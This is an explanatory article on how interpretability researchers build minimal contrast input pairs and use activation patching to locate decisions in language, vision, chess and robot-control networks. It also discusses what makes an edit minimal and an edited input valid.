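# Building minimal contrast inputs to locate decisions in vision, game and control networks

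## How a pair of inputs locates a decision

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and lead a neural network to different decisions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use contrast pairs for localization, which means finding the part of a network that a decision depends on. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern those steps. Because no programmer writes the resulting rules, researchers have to experiment on the trained network to discover them.

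Much of the technique comes from work on language models, networks that predict the next word of a text. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The natural next word is "Mary". If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the natural next word becomes "John". The original sentence is the clean input, and the edited version is the contrast input. Many papers call the contrast input "corrupted", although nothing is wrong with it.

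The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another.

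### Two runs and one replacement

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a vector of numbers, and each of its layers updates that vector. These vectors are activations, as are the outputs of the attention heads and other components inside a layer. Activation patching replaces one of them and leaves the rest of the network alone:

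1. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the contrast input and record the output.
3. Run it on the contrast input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value. The network computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the output of step 2, then repeat for the next component.

The component can range from a whole layer to one token's vector at one layer. If replacing a single activation turns "John" back into "Mary", that activation carried the information that separates the two sentences.

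Researchers usually measure the change on a logarithmic scale. An outcome with probability p has log odds of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 4 at 98% and about −4 at 2%. For two competing words, they use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the network computes for a word before converting all the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

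The logarithm is used because components of these networks mostly add to the scores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. On the log scale, the addition counts the same in both cases.

To compare sentences with each other, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

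effect = (patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean output completely. Suppose the logit difference is +3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the contrast run, and a patch brings it to +2.1. The effect is 5.6 / 7, or 0.8. This measure can mislead, because a patch that breaks the network and leaves both names equally likely brings the difference to 0, which gives an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each name separately.

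Nanda patched the John and Mary pair at every token and every layer. In the early layers, only the position of the swapped name mattered. Around layers 7 and 8 of the model's 12, the effect moved to the last word, "to", where the network reads out its prediction. Some of this was inevitable, because the inputs differ only at the swapped name and only the last position counts at the end. The new findings were that the move is abrupt and that the information does not pass through the words in between. The experiment did not reveal what the network does with the information. The results would be the same whether the network marks the repeated name as a duplicate and sends that mark to the last word, or sends the name itself and detects the duplication there.

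### Two directions, two answers

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean activations into the contrast run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean decision. Noising puts contrast activations into the clean run to test whether a component's clean value is necessary to keep the decision. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two as mirror images.

Suppose a toy network decides whether a street photograph contains a stop sign. Detector A outputs 1 if the picture has a red surface and 0 if not. Detector B does the same for an eight-sided outline. Unit C combines their outputs, and the log odds of "stop sign" are 8C − 4, so they are +4 when C is 1 and −4 when C is 0. The clean input shows a street with a stop sign, and the contrast input shows the same street without the sign. Both detectors output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run.

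Suppose C is an AND, which outputs 1 only if A and B both do. Overwriting A in the clean run with its contrast value, 0, switches C off and takes the log odds from +4 to −4. Overwriting B does the same, so both detectors are necessary. In the contrast run, giving A its clean value leaves B at 0, so C stays off and the log odds stay at −4. Giving only B its clean value fails in the same way. A researcher who ran only this second test, one component at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither detector helps the network recognize stop signs.

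Now let C be an OR, which outputs 1 if either detector does. Overwriting A in the clean run changes nothing, because B still keeps C at 1, so the test for necessity misses A. Giving A its clean value in the contrast run is enough to switch C on and raise the log odds all the way to +4, so the test for sufficiency finds A. Both results are the same for B.

| How C joins A and B | Clean run | Contrast run | Clean run, A from contrast | Contrast run, A from clean |
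|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| OR | +4 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| Average of A and B | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

If an average replaces the gate, patching either detector produces half the full effect in both directions. Patching C itself flips the decision in every row and in both directions, but this doesn't show that C computes the decision. C receives the results of earlier components, so a unit that only relays a decision scores as highly as one that computes it.

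Real networks contain both kinds of wiring. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied both noising and denoising to GPT-2 small on the name task and sorted its connections by which direction found them. Connections found only by noising behaved like AND gates, where cutting one did about as much damage as cutting two. Connections found only by denoising behaved like OR gates, where cutting one had little effect. The OR gates nearly always joined components with the same function, whereas the AND gates typically joined components with different functions. Most automated searches for the relevant parts of a network use only noising, so they tend to miss components that duplicate each other's function.

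Wang and colleagues had already found a more awkward form of duplication, in which some heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output only after the experimenter disables the heads that normally do so. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classes such backups as preemption and distinguishes them from overdetermination, in which several causes are active at once and each would be enough alone. In both cases, a method that changes one component at a time understates that component's importance, though it may still detect some of it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible.

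A component can also pass one test and fail the other. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examined transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two copying tasks. In one training condition, averaging away the second layer's attention left performance on the "copy last" task largely intact, so that attention was not necessary. Giving it clean activations in the contrast run restored accuracy to the clean level, so it was sufficient.

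The labels "necessary" and "sufficient" depend on which input the experimenter calls clean. Either sentence in the John and Mary pair could be the clean one, and swapping them turns a test of sufficiency into a test of necessity. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used this symmetry on 160 pairs of prompts, patching activations from the clean run into the contrast run, then swapping the two prompts and patching again. The labels are easier to interpret when the contrast input lacks the feature altogether, like the street without its sign.

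### Whatever both inputs share stays invisible

Suppose the contrast photograph keeps the stop sign but shows it painted blue. Detector A now outputs 0 and detector B still outputs 1. Under the AND wiring, the decision flips, and patching A's value from either run into the other flips the decision there. Patching B changes nothing because its value is 1 in both runs. B is as necessary as it was before, but this pair cannot show that. Under the OR wiring, the blue sign still counts as a stop sign, so the two photographs are not a contrast pair.

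In large networks too, a component with equal activations in both runs has an effect of exactly zero, however much the decision relies on it. The John and Mary pair can't show how GPT-2 small determines that the next word should be a name, since both sentences call for one. Experimenters rely on such matches to hold constant whatever they are not studying. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that register the language. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall.

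The second input therefore helps define the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, states that "the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". It pairs every sentence with a fixed second input, because methods tested with different second inputs would be tested on different tasks. In the name task, for instance, replacing a name with a random one turns the problem into choosing the right name over a random name.

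The two inputs can also differ too much. If they have little in common, nearly every activation changes, and patching points to components all over the network. The edit should therefore be minimal, changing as little as possible beyond the feature under test.

Some experimenters avoid writing a second sentence by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for related ones, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, they measured how important each layer was for recalling facts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swaps produced barely any. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. They recommend swaps because they suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on real text, though they don't call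 the noise results illusory.

Paired prompts are now routine in work on language models, as is some filtering of the pairs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, kept only pairs whose two runs differed by more than a set margin, because a tiny gap between the clean and contrast runs leaves almost nothing to restore. *reward-lens* (2026) takes its pairs from preference data, in which people have preferred one of two answers. This saves the work of building pairs, but two freely written answers may differ in many respects at once.

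### A place in the input and a place in the network

A network's decision can be traced to parts of the input or to parts of the network itself. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the first task feature attribution and the second component attribution, and notes that largely separate research communities work on them with much the same techniques. The standard example of feature attribution is occlusion, in which one covers each region of a picture in turn with a grey square and records how the prediction changes. The result is a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that matter to the prediction. In component attribution, one changes the network's activations and leaves the picture as it is.

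An explanation that identifies part of the input, such as a wheel or a face, is easy to understand but doesn't show how the network used that part. An explanation that identifies a component of the network shows where some of the computation happens but can be hard to interpret. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) scored the components of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by how much they contribute to each prediction. The photographs on which a component scored highest generally looked alike, but for some components they fit no single concept.

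In chess, a network's decision can depend on its activations at squares where the two inputs are identical. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero, which holds one vector for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model holds one for each token. One of the paper's input pairs differs only on the square h6. Patching contrast activations into the clean run showed that h6 mattered most in the early layers. In the middle layers the important square was h4, where White's rook gives checkmate two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, the destination of White's best move. The contents of h4 and g6 are the same in both inputs, so a researcher who searched only where the inputs differ would have missed them. Over the whole set of puzzles, patching the later move's square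 at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The average for the most influential unrelated square was 0.55.

### Why words are easy to swap

Text suits this method unusually well. A sentence is a sequence of separate words, so changing one leaves the others exactly the same, and with a little care over grammar the result is another ordinary sentence. The main technical requirement is that both versions have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs that don't meet this requirement.

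Image classifiers take a grid of pixels and return a score for each category, such as "goat" or "bicycle". A single pixel means nothing alone, and a dog in a photograph covers thousands of them. Removing the dog leaves a hole to fill and a shadow on the grass. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) noted in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* that images had no equivalent of the word swap. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and paired existing photographs whose labels differ in one word, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The backgrounds of the two photographs differ too. Even so, the photograph pairs pointed to processing blocks in the middle of the network, while random noise pointed only to the last block.

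Images are harder to edit than questions. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) changed one property at a time in questions and in the matching pictures. They discarded fewer than 1% of the reworded questions and about 10% of the edited images, because the edit had failed or had changed other parts of the picture.

Many experimenters still use the easier method of corrupting or replacing the whole image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds strong noise to everything the model receives from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the picture with random pixels and, as a check, with plain black or white. The choice of replacement hardly mattered for questions about location and relations. For recognition, patching restored 81.9% accuracy with random pixels and 91.7% with either plain colour,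 so the recognition result depends partly on the contrast image.

An image edit is also harder to trace through the network than a text edit. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) compared both kinds of pair in the same models. When two prompts differed in one word, patching could be done one position at a time. When the images differed, the activations for the unchanged prompt could differ too, because the model mixes image information into them, so the patch had to be tested at three separate sites.

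Game networks take the state of a game and return a probability for each available move. In chess, moving one piece can change what other pieces can do. Shifting a pawn by one square can open a line for a bishop or leave a king in an impossible check. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) therefore uses only edited positions that are valid under the rules. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that even a valid edited position has no move history, because it comes from no actual game, and that some chess networks take the preceding positions as part of their input.

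A policy is a function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Game networks are policies too, but control policies steer a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body, and a robot's observations come from several linked sensors. The policy in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) takes pictures from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist, as well as the robot's readings of its own posture and a written instruction. An edit that moves a cup in one picture must also move it consistently in the other, which shows the cup from a different angle and distance.

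The robot policy outputs a block of 32 actions of seven numbers each, so an experimenter can't compare the log odds of two answers, as with "Mary" and "John". Each action also changes the next observation, so two runs that begin with a small difference soon diverge. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) therefore patches whole episodes. It records the policy's activations throughout one task and writes them into another attempt at every time step. If the second attempt outlasts the recording, the patch stops and the policy continues without it.

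## What makes an edit minimal

Under the standard definition, a minimal edit produces the closest input that receives the other decision. The definition comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to an input that would have changed a model's output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2018. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the bank would have granted the loan if the person had earned £45,000.

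Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for such a change as an optimization problem. A contrast pair also needs an edited input that could really occur, which adds a second condition:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ is valid

Here x is the clean input, x′ is the contrast input, f is the network, y′ is the other decision, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. An input is valid if it could occur in its domain, given the domain's rules, physics or data.

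The search is easier if the condition on the decision becomes a penalty. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) explains that Wachter and colleagues minimized λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term grows as the output moves away from the desired one, the second grows with the size of the edit, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term keeps x′ valid, so the search may end at an input that could never occur.

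*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) instead uses the nearest training example with a different label. That example is real, so it is certainly valid. But the nearest photograph of a street without a stop sign may also show different cars and weather.

### Closest by what measure

Researchers don't agree on how to measure distance. Gajcin and Dusparic compared 14 methods and found that all of them aimed for closeness but measured it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

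For images, the simplest measures compare the two pictures pixel by pixel, but they can rank the same edits differently. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. One edit adds faint noise that shifts every number by 1/255, too little for anyone to see. Another edit turns a single black pixel white. The pixel edit is far smaller by the number of changed pixels (1 against 50,176), and it is also smaller by the sum of all the changes, known as the L1 distance (3 against 590). The noise is smaller by the largest single change (0.004 against 1). The two are nearly equal by ordinary straight-line distance, known as L2 (1.5 for the noise and 1.7 for the pixel).

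Wachter and colleagues preferred a weighted L1 distance because it tends to confine the edit to a few input values. Most methods for images still rely on such fixed formulas, according to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025). *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) combines two measures to look for the smallest change to the fewest pixels. In one example, a classifier has missed a tumour in a brain scan, and the method finds a slight alteration that makes the classifier report one.

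None of these formulas takes account of what the picture shows. An experimenter can instead count the objects or board squares that change, or the underlying factors, meaning the separate facts about a scene that determine how it looks. A third option is to compare the activations that a trained network computes for the two inputs. Every measure has trouble with some edits:

| Edit | Pixels | Objects or squares | Underlying factors | Learned representation |
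|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise on a photograph | Tiny change | None | None | Large in the network it fools |
| Photograph mirrored left to right | Nearly all change | All move | One | Often small |
| Pawn removed from a chess position | Not applicable | One square | One piece, many tactical facts | Depends on the network |
| Box added to a scene | The box and its shadow | One added, others hidden | One cause, several effects | Depends on the network |

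Adversarial noise is designed to make a network err while the picture looks the same to a person. A search that minimizes pixel distance tends to find such noise, and *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes this as a notorious difficulty with images. Counting changed objects instead of pixels helps only if the experimenter edits the scene and then redraws the picture, which rules out noise. Otherwise noise counts as the smallest edit, because it changes no objects.

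Mirroring a photograph changes nearly every pixel. Yet for a network that steers a car, a mirrored bend in an empty road is a natural contrast input, because the correct action changes from left to right and little else that matters for steering changes.

Counting changed squares can make an edit to a chess position look smaller than it is. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on f1 and a pawn on f2, and Black has a bishop on c5 with nothing between it and the pawn. Removing the pawn puts the king in check, opens a file for the rook, takes a defender away from e3 and g3, and leaves White a pawn down. If the network then prefers another move, we cannot tell from this edit which of these changes was responsible. Puri and colleagues, whose work Gajcin and Dusparic review, removed pieces like this to explain a chess program's moves.

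Suppose the box stands on a table, casts a shadow and hides a cup. Leaving out the shadow would change fewer pixels, but no camera could take the resulting picture. The philosopher David Lewis faced a similar problem when he defined counterfactual statements by the closest imaginable world in which their premise is true. He held that a close world keeps the laws of nature but may differ in particular facts (Freiesleben, 2020, *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*). By that standard, the box is the change, and its shadow is a consequence that adds nothing to the distance. Hiding the cup is also a consequence, but the network may respond to the cup's absence, which therefore remains a rival explanation. Lewis admitted that similarity was the weak spot of his theory.

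Measuring distance in a learned representation seems to avoid such bookkeeping, since two inputs are close if a trained network computes similar activations for both. Freiesleben gives two reasons to doubt a distance measured just before a classifier's final layers. A single unit there may respond to several unrelated things, so the distance need not follow meaning. Adversarial images also look almost identical to the originals, so even a measure that matched human judgement would rate them as close, and the search would still find them. Localization is harder still if the measure comes from the network under study, because the experimenter then selects inputs using the same activations the experiment is supposed to investigate. A measure from another network avoids this but misses any differences that network fails to represent.

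### Too little and too much

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) classify edits by what they change rather than by how much. They studied networks that play Atari games. The game program stores the game's state and draws the screen from it, and the network's only input is the screen.

A distortion changes the pixels but not the game state or any concept a person would use to describe it. Adversarial noise is the standard example. A semantics-preserving edit changes the game state but leaves the concept of interest intact, such as reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry. A fat-hand edit is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter. For example, teleporting the player's character to a new position may also change its distance from every enemy.

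Whether an edit preserves semantics or is fat-handed depends on the hypothesis. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Mirroring the bricks preserves any gap in the wall, so it suits testing whether the network responds to gaps. But it also moves the gap relative to the ball and paddle, so it is fat-handed for testing aim. Atrey and colleagues also tried mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together.

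Semantics-preserving edits leave the concept under test unchanged, so they cannot serve as contrast inputs, but they are useful as controls. If the decision changes anyway, the network is responding to something else that the edit changed.

### Adversarial examples, explanations and masks

Without the validity condition, the optimization used to find counterfactual explanations also produces adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". In their view, work on adversarial examples differed in using unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many values, and in producing images that did not represent possible worlds.

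Browne and Swift reject both sparsity and real-world possibility as ways to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers had shown that changing one pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and this edit explains nothing even though it is as sparse as possible. Adversarial images also work when printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the real difference is whether the inputs mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and the redness of one pixel does not. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) support the claim of formal equivalence in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identified conditions under which popular methods of the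 two kinds are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. If an image classifier were always right, a search could still find the nearest 9 to a given 3, which would be a counterfactual, but no adversarial example could exist. He adds, as a lesser difference, that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Against Browne and Swift, he points to adversarial examples in tables of meaningful data and to meaningful counterfactuals for images.

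He also explains why the search so often finds adversarial examples in images. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and photographs with different labels lie far apart. An input that is close to a photograph but has a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's answers on such inputs are unreliable.

The perfect classifier does show that the definitions differ, but this helps little when the classifier is imperfect. Telling the two apart requires the correct label, which the search does not provide.

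Whether the network answers correctly also doesn't separate contrast inputs from adversarial examples. Removing a stop sign changes the right answer along with the network's answer. But *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows edits that change a classifier's choice between "lizard" and "crocodile" by swapping rocks for grass behind an unchanged lizard. The right answer is "lizard" in both pictures, so the classifier must be wrong about one of them, and the edited picture could count as adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. The pair is still a good test of whether the classifier relies on the background, because the experimenter can say which feature of the scene changed.

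Freiesleben cites the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial noise exploits patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. If that is right, patching between a photograph and its adversarial version would find components that respond to those patterns, but not necessarily the components that recognize a stop sign by its colour and outline.

Counterfactual explanations often serve the person affected by a decision, so their measure of distance may reflect how hard a change would be for that person. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) defines the cost of a change as the effort and resources needed to carry it out in the real world. These don't matter for localization, where moving a building can be as easy as moving a cup. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that two game states may look alike but be many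 moves apart, so reaching one would be poor advice for a player in the other. A contrast pair can still include both states, as long as each could occur.

Masking an input removes information without specifying what should replace it. If a grey square covers the stop sign, the network receives neither a street with a sign nor a street without one. Atrey and colleagues note that a game's drawing process would never produce a masked screen, and that the network's function may not be well defined for one. A contrast input would replace the sign with the street behind it.

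### The smallest edit and the clearest edit

Freiesleben argues for the smallest edit because unnecessary changes look like causes. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and the explanation is that it would have accepted a man with a higher income. If the higher income alone would have been enough, the explanation wrongly suggests that her sex counted against her.

Activation patching is less sensitive to extra differences between the inputs, because a component that responds to a difference without affecting the output will show no effect. Extra differences that do change the output, even slightly, still distort the results, because the components that carry them will also show an effect.

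One remedy is to undo the edit piece by piece. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method called growing spheres, which samples inputs at increasing distances from the original until one produces the other decision. It then resets the changed values to their originals, starting with the smallest change, to find which changes the new decision doesn't depend on. This removes most unnecessary changes, but a quite different edit might be smaller.

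The smallest edit also leaves the contrast input barely past the point where the decision changes. Suppose the log odds of "stop sign" are +4 for the clean input and −0.01 for the contrast input. If patching one component raises the contrast input's log odds by 0.02, half a percent of the gap, the answer changes back to "stop sign". An experimenter who counted only reversed decisions would call that component decisive. If a larger edit had taken the log odds to −4, a 0.02 increase would not reverse the decision. Attackers have a similar reason to avoid the smallest edit. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples farther past the boundary are often more effective and transfer better between models.

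Bender and colleagues go further and report no distance scores, although such scores are common in research on image counterfactuals. They argue that spreading many small changes over an image scores well but tells the user nothing, whereas a readable edit clearly changes one factor. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, had warned that even a realistic edit may exploit a local quirk of the classifier. Bender and colleagues therefore checked whether each edit also changed the decision of a second classifier, trained separately to imitate the first.

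On portraits classified by hair colour, two older methods, DiME and ACE, changed most decisions through faint alterations. Only 20% of DiME's successful edits and 33% of ACE's also worked on a second classifier, compared with 83% for the paper's own image generator, which visibly changes hair colour or sex. But an edit that works on both classifiers is not necessarily meaningful. Another method, SCE, reached 96.5%, often by painting masks and textures onto the faces.

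In place of distance, Bender and colleagues measure how the change is divided among factors:

sparsity = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of factors, and L1 and L2 are the two distances described above, applied to the factors instead of the pixels. The portraits have two factors, blondness and maleness. A change in blondness alone scores 1, and an equal change in both scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how strong the change is. It also misses changes to anything other than the two factors, so an edit that made the person look older could still score 1.

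Their own generator would probably score badly on distance, because it pushes the chosen factor to the most extreme value found in a set of real images, even if a smaller step would change the decision. The objection is still sound, as the comparison of faint noise with a single pixel shows. It applies mainly to inputs that can change by degrees, unlike pawns on a chessboard or links in a graph, which are either present or absent. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), which edits graphs, scores changes to nodes, links and types of link separately.

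### Minimal for which question

An edit is minimal only relative to a hypothesis and to the alternative decision the experimenter chose. For example, a clock display that forms each digit from seven bars might show a 6. Switching off the lower-left bar gives a 5, and switching on the upper-right bar gives an 8. Both edits change one bar, so the 5 and the 8 are equally close to the 6. The first pair tests how a network distinguishes 6 from 5, and the second how it distinguishes 6 from 8. Freiesleben's definition allows for such ties, and for searches that aim at one particular decision. If the experimenter doesn't choose a target, incidental details of the search determine which decision it reaches.

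The hypothesis determines which changes belong together. To test whether a network relies on the presence of a stop sign, an experimenter removes the sign, its pole and its shadow, which together count as one change. To test whether the network relies on the colour red, the experimenter repaints the sign. Removing the sign would be a fat-hand edit in this second test, because it would also remove the outline and the lettering.

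To find where a chess network looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues chose edits that have little effect on a weaker network's output. Such an edit changes which move is best but mostly preserves the position's more obvious features. For testing a hypothesis about looking ahead, these two properties matter more than how many squares change.

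## What makes an edited input valid

Researchers often describe a valid input as one that lies on the data manifold, the small region of all possible inputs in which real inputs lie. Anything outside that region is off-manifold. The phrase runs together five requirements, and an input can meet some of them while failing others:

| Requirement | An input that meets it but fails the next one |
|---|---|
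| Well-formed: it fits the format that the network accepts | A chessboard with two white kings |
| Allowed by the rules of the game or the laws of physics | A white bishop on a1 with a white pawn on b2 |
| Reachable from a normal start | A chess position in which White has five knights |
| Likely in the data | Two ordinary camera pictures that show one cup in two different places |
| Consistent across time and sensors | (no further requirement) |

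The bishop on a1 breaks no rule about where pieces may stand, but no game can produce the position, because a bishop can enter that corner only through b2, which is blocked by a white pawn that has never moved. Five knights are possible, because a pawn that crosses the board may become a knight, but they are rare because players almost always choose a queen. Each of the two camera pictures is common on its own, so a test that checks one picture at a time will pass both and miss the mismatch between them. An edited chess position can have a similar mismatch if the network also reads the preceding positions and the edit leaves those unchanged.

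### Editing the state and redrawing the picture

For Atari games, Atrey and colleagues set out the causes of a network's decision as a chain:

game state → pixels → network → action → next game state

The first arrow represents the program's drawing process. An experimenter can change the state before the program draws it, or change the pixels afterward.

To move the ball in Breakout, an experimenter can edit the game state by changing the ball's stored coordinates. The program then draws the ball in its new place and background where the ball was, by the same rules as during play. Painting over the ball instead changes the screen but not the state, which still contains a ball. If the experimenter paints a grey square, no state of the game would produce the resulting screen. Paint that matches the background may happen to give a valid screen, because the screen looks the same after the player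 has missed the ball. The network would then be responding to a lost ball, which may not be what the experimenter meant to test.

Redrawing guarantees only that the picture matches some state, and that state can still be impossible. For example, no ball could have knocked out a brick in the middle of a wall while every brick around it was still in place. If the network reads several recent frames, all of them must be redrawn, or the ball will seem to jump.

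With photographs, the state is the scene, and the drawing process is the light and camera. The experimenter has no stored coordinates to change, so the options are to photograph a rearranged scene, build the scene in a 3D program, or train a network that imitates the drawing process.

### The case against invalid inputs

The objection to invalid inputs has three steps:

1. Training never covered inputs of this kind.
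2. The network's response may therefore come from the oddity of the input, and not from the feature that the experimenter changed.
3. The response is therefore poor evidence about how the network makes its normal decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from masked inputs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested ResNet-50 on photographs with small squares blacked out. As they blacked out more squares, the network's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated categories, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". A photograph of a flatworm covered in scattered black squares looks slightly like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning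 to the original ones.

The researchers also tried filling the squares with the average colour of the whole collection, one random colour for each picture, or random noise, with a different colour for each pixel. These fillings worked no better. Blurring the squares reduced the bias without removing it, but blur leaves some of the original information in place. People could still roughly recognize photographs that were blurred all over.

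This bias can make an explanation worthless. LIME, a common explanation method, masks many random combinations of regions and scores each region by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different mask colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Covering the top-ranked regions also changed the network's answers no faster than covering random ones.

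A mask removes information as well as adding something unfamiliar, so the lost information alone could still explain these results. Retraining separates the two effects. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with half of the squares blacked out gave much more stable answers under the same masks. The masks removed as much information as before, so unfamiliarity must have caused much of the original instability. This supports the second step of the objection and shows that an experimenter can make the first step false by changing the training. But the retrained network is a different network, so findings about it may not hold for the original.

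Some networks can handle masked inputs without retraining. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and treats each one as a token, so an experimenter can drop unwanted tokens without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that the transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same even with large parts of the picture missing. Blacking out the squares changed its predictions more than dropping the tokens did, but much less than it changed ResNet-50's.

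That result does not extend to every vision transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show one that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, it answers "healthy", although the tumour is still in plain view. The errors lean systematically toward "healthy", and the researchers measure the lean by comparing how often the network gives each answer with and without masks:

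bias = Σ p(answer | masked) × log [p(answer | masked) / p(answer | intact)]

If a network classifies 50% of intact scans as healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is 0 if masking doesn't change these proportions.

Sridhar and colleagues then adjusted only the network's output scores. They replaced the scores z with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the answers on masked inputs matched those on intact ones. For a network with two possible answers, this correction has only six adjustable numbers. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, so they call the bias superficial, though they allow that other networks may be harder to correct. If such a small correction recovers "tumour", the evidence for the tumour must have reached the output, so we could still learn about the network's internal processing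 from the masked scan. But without the correction, the lean toward "healthy" would distort the results of activation patching.

### What the network learned and what it did not

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual form of the objection too weak. Earlier researchers had complained that, with unfamiliar inputs, nobody can tell whether the drop in performance comes from the lost information or from the unfamiliarity. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained network, because replacing the features changed that network's confidence. A different network, trained on such inputs, might have responded differently.

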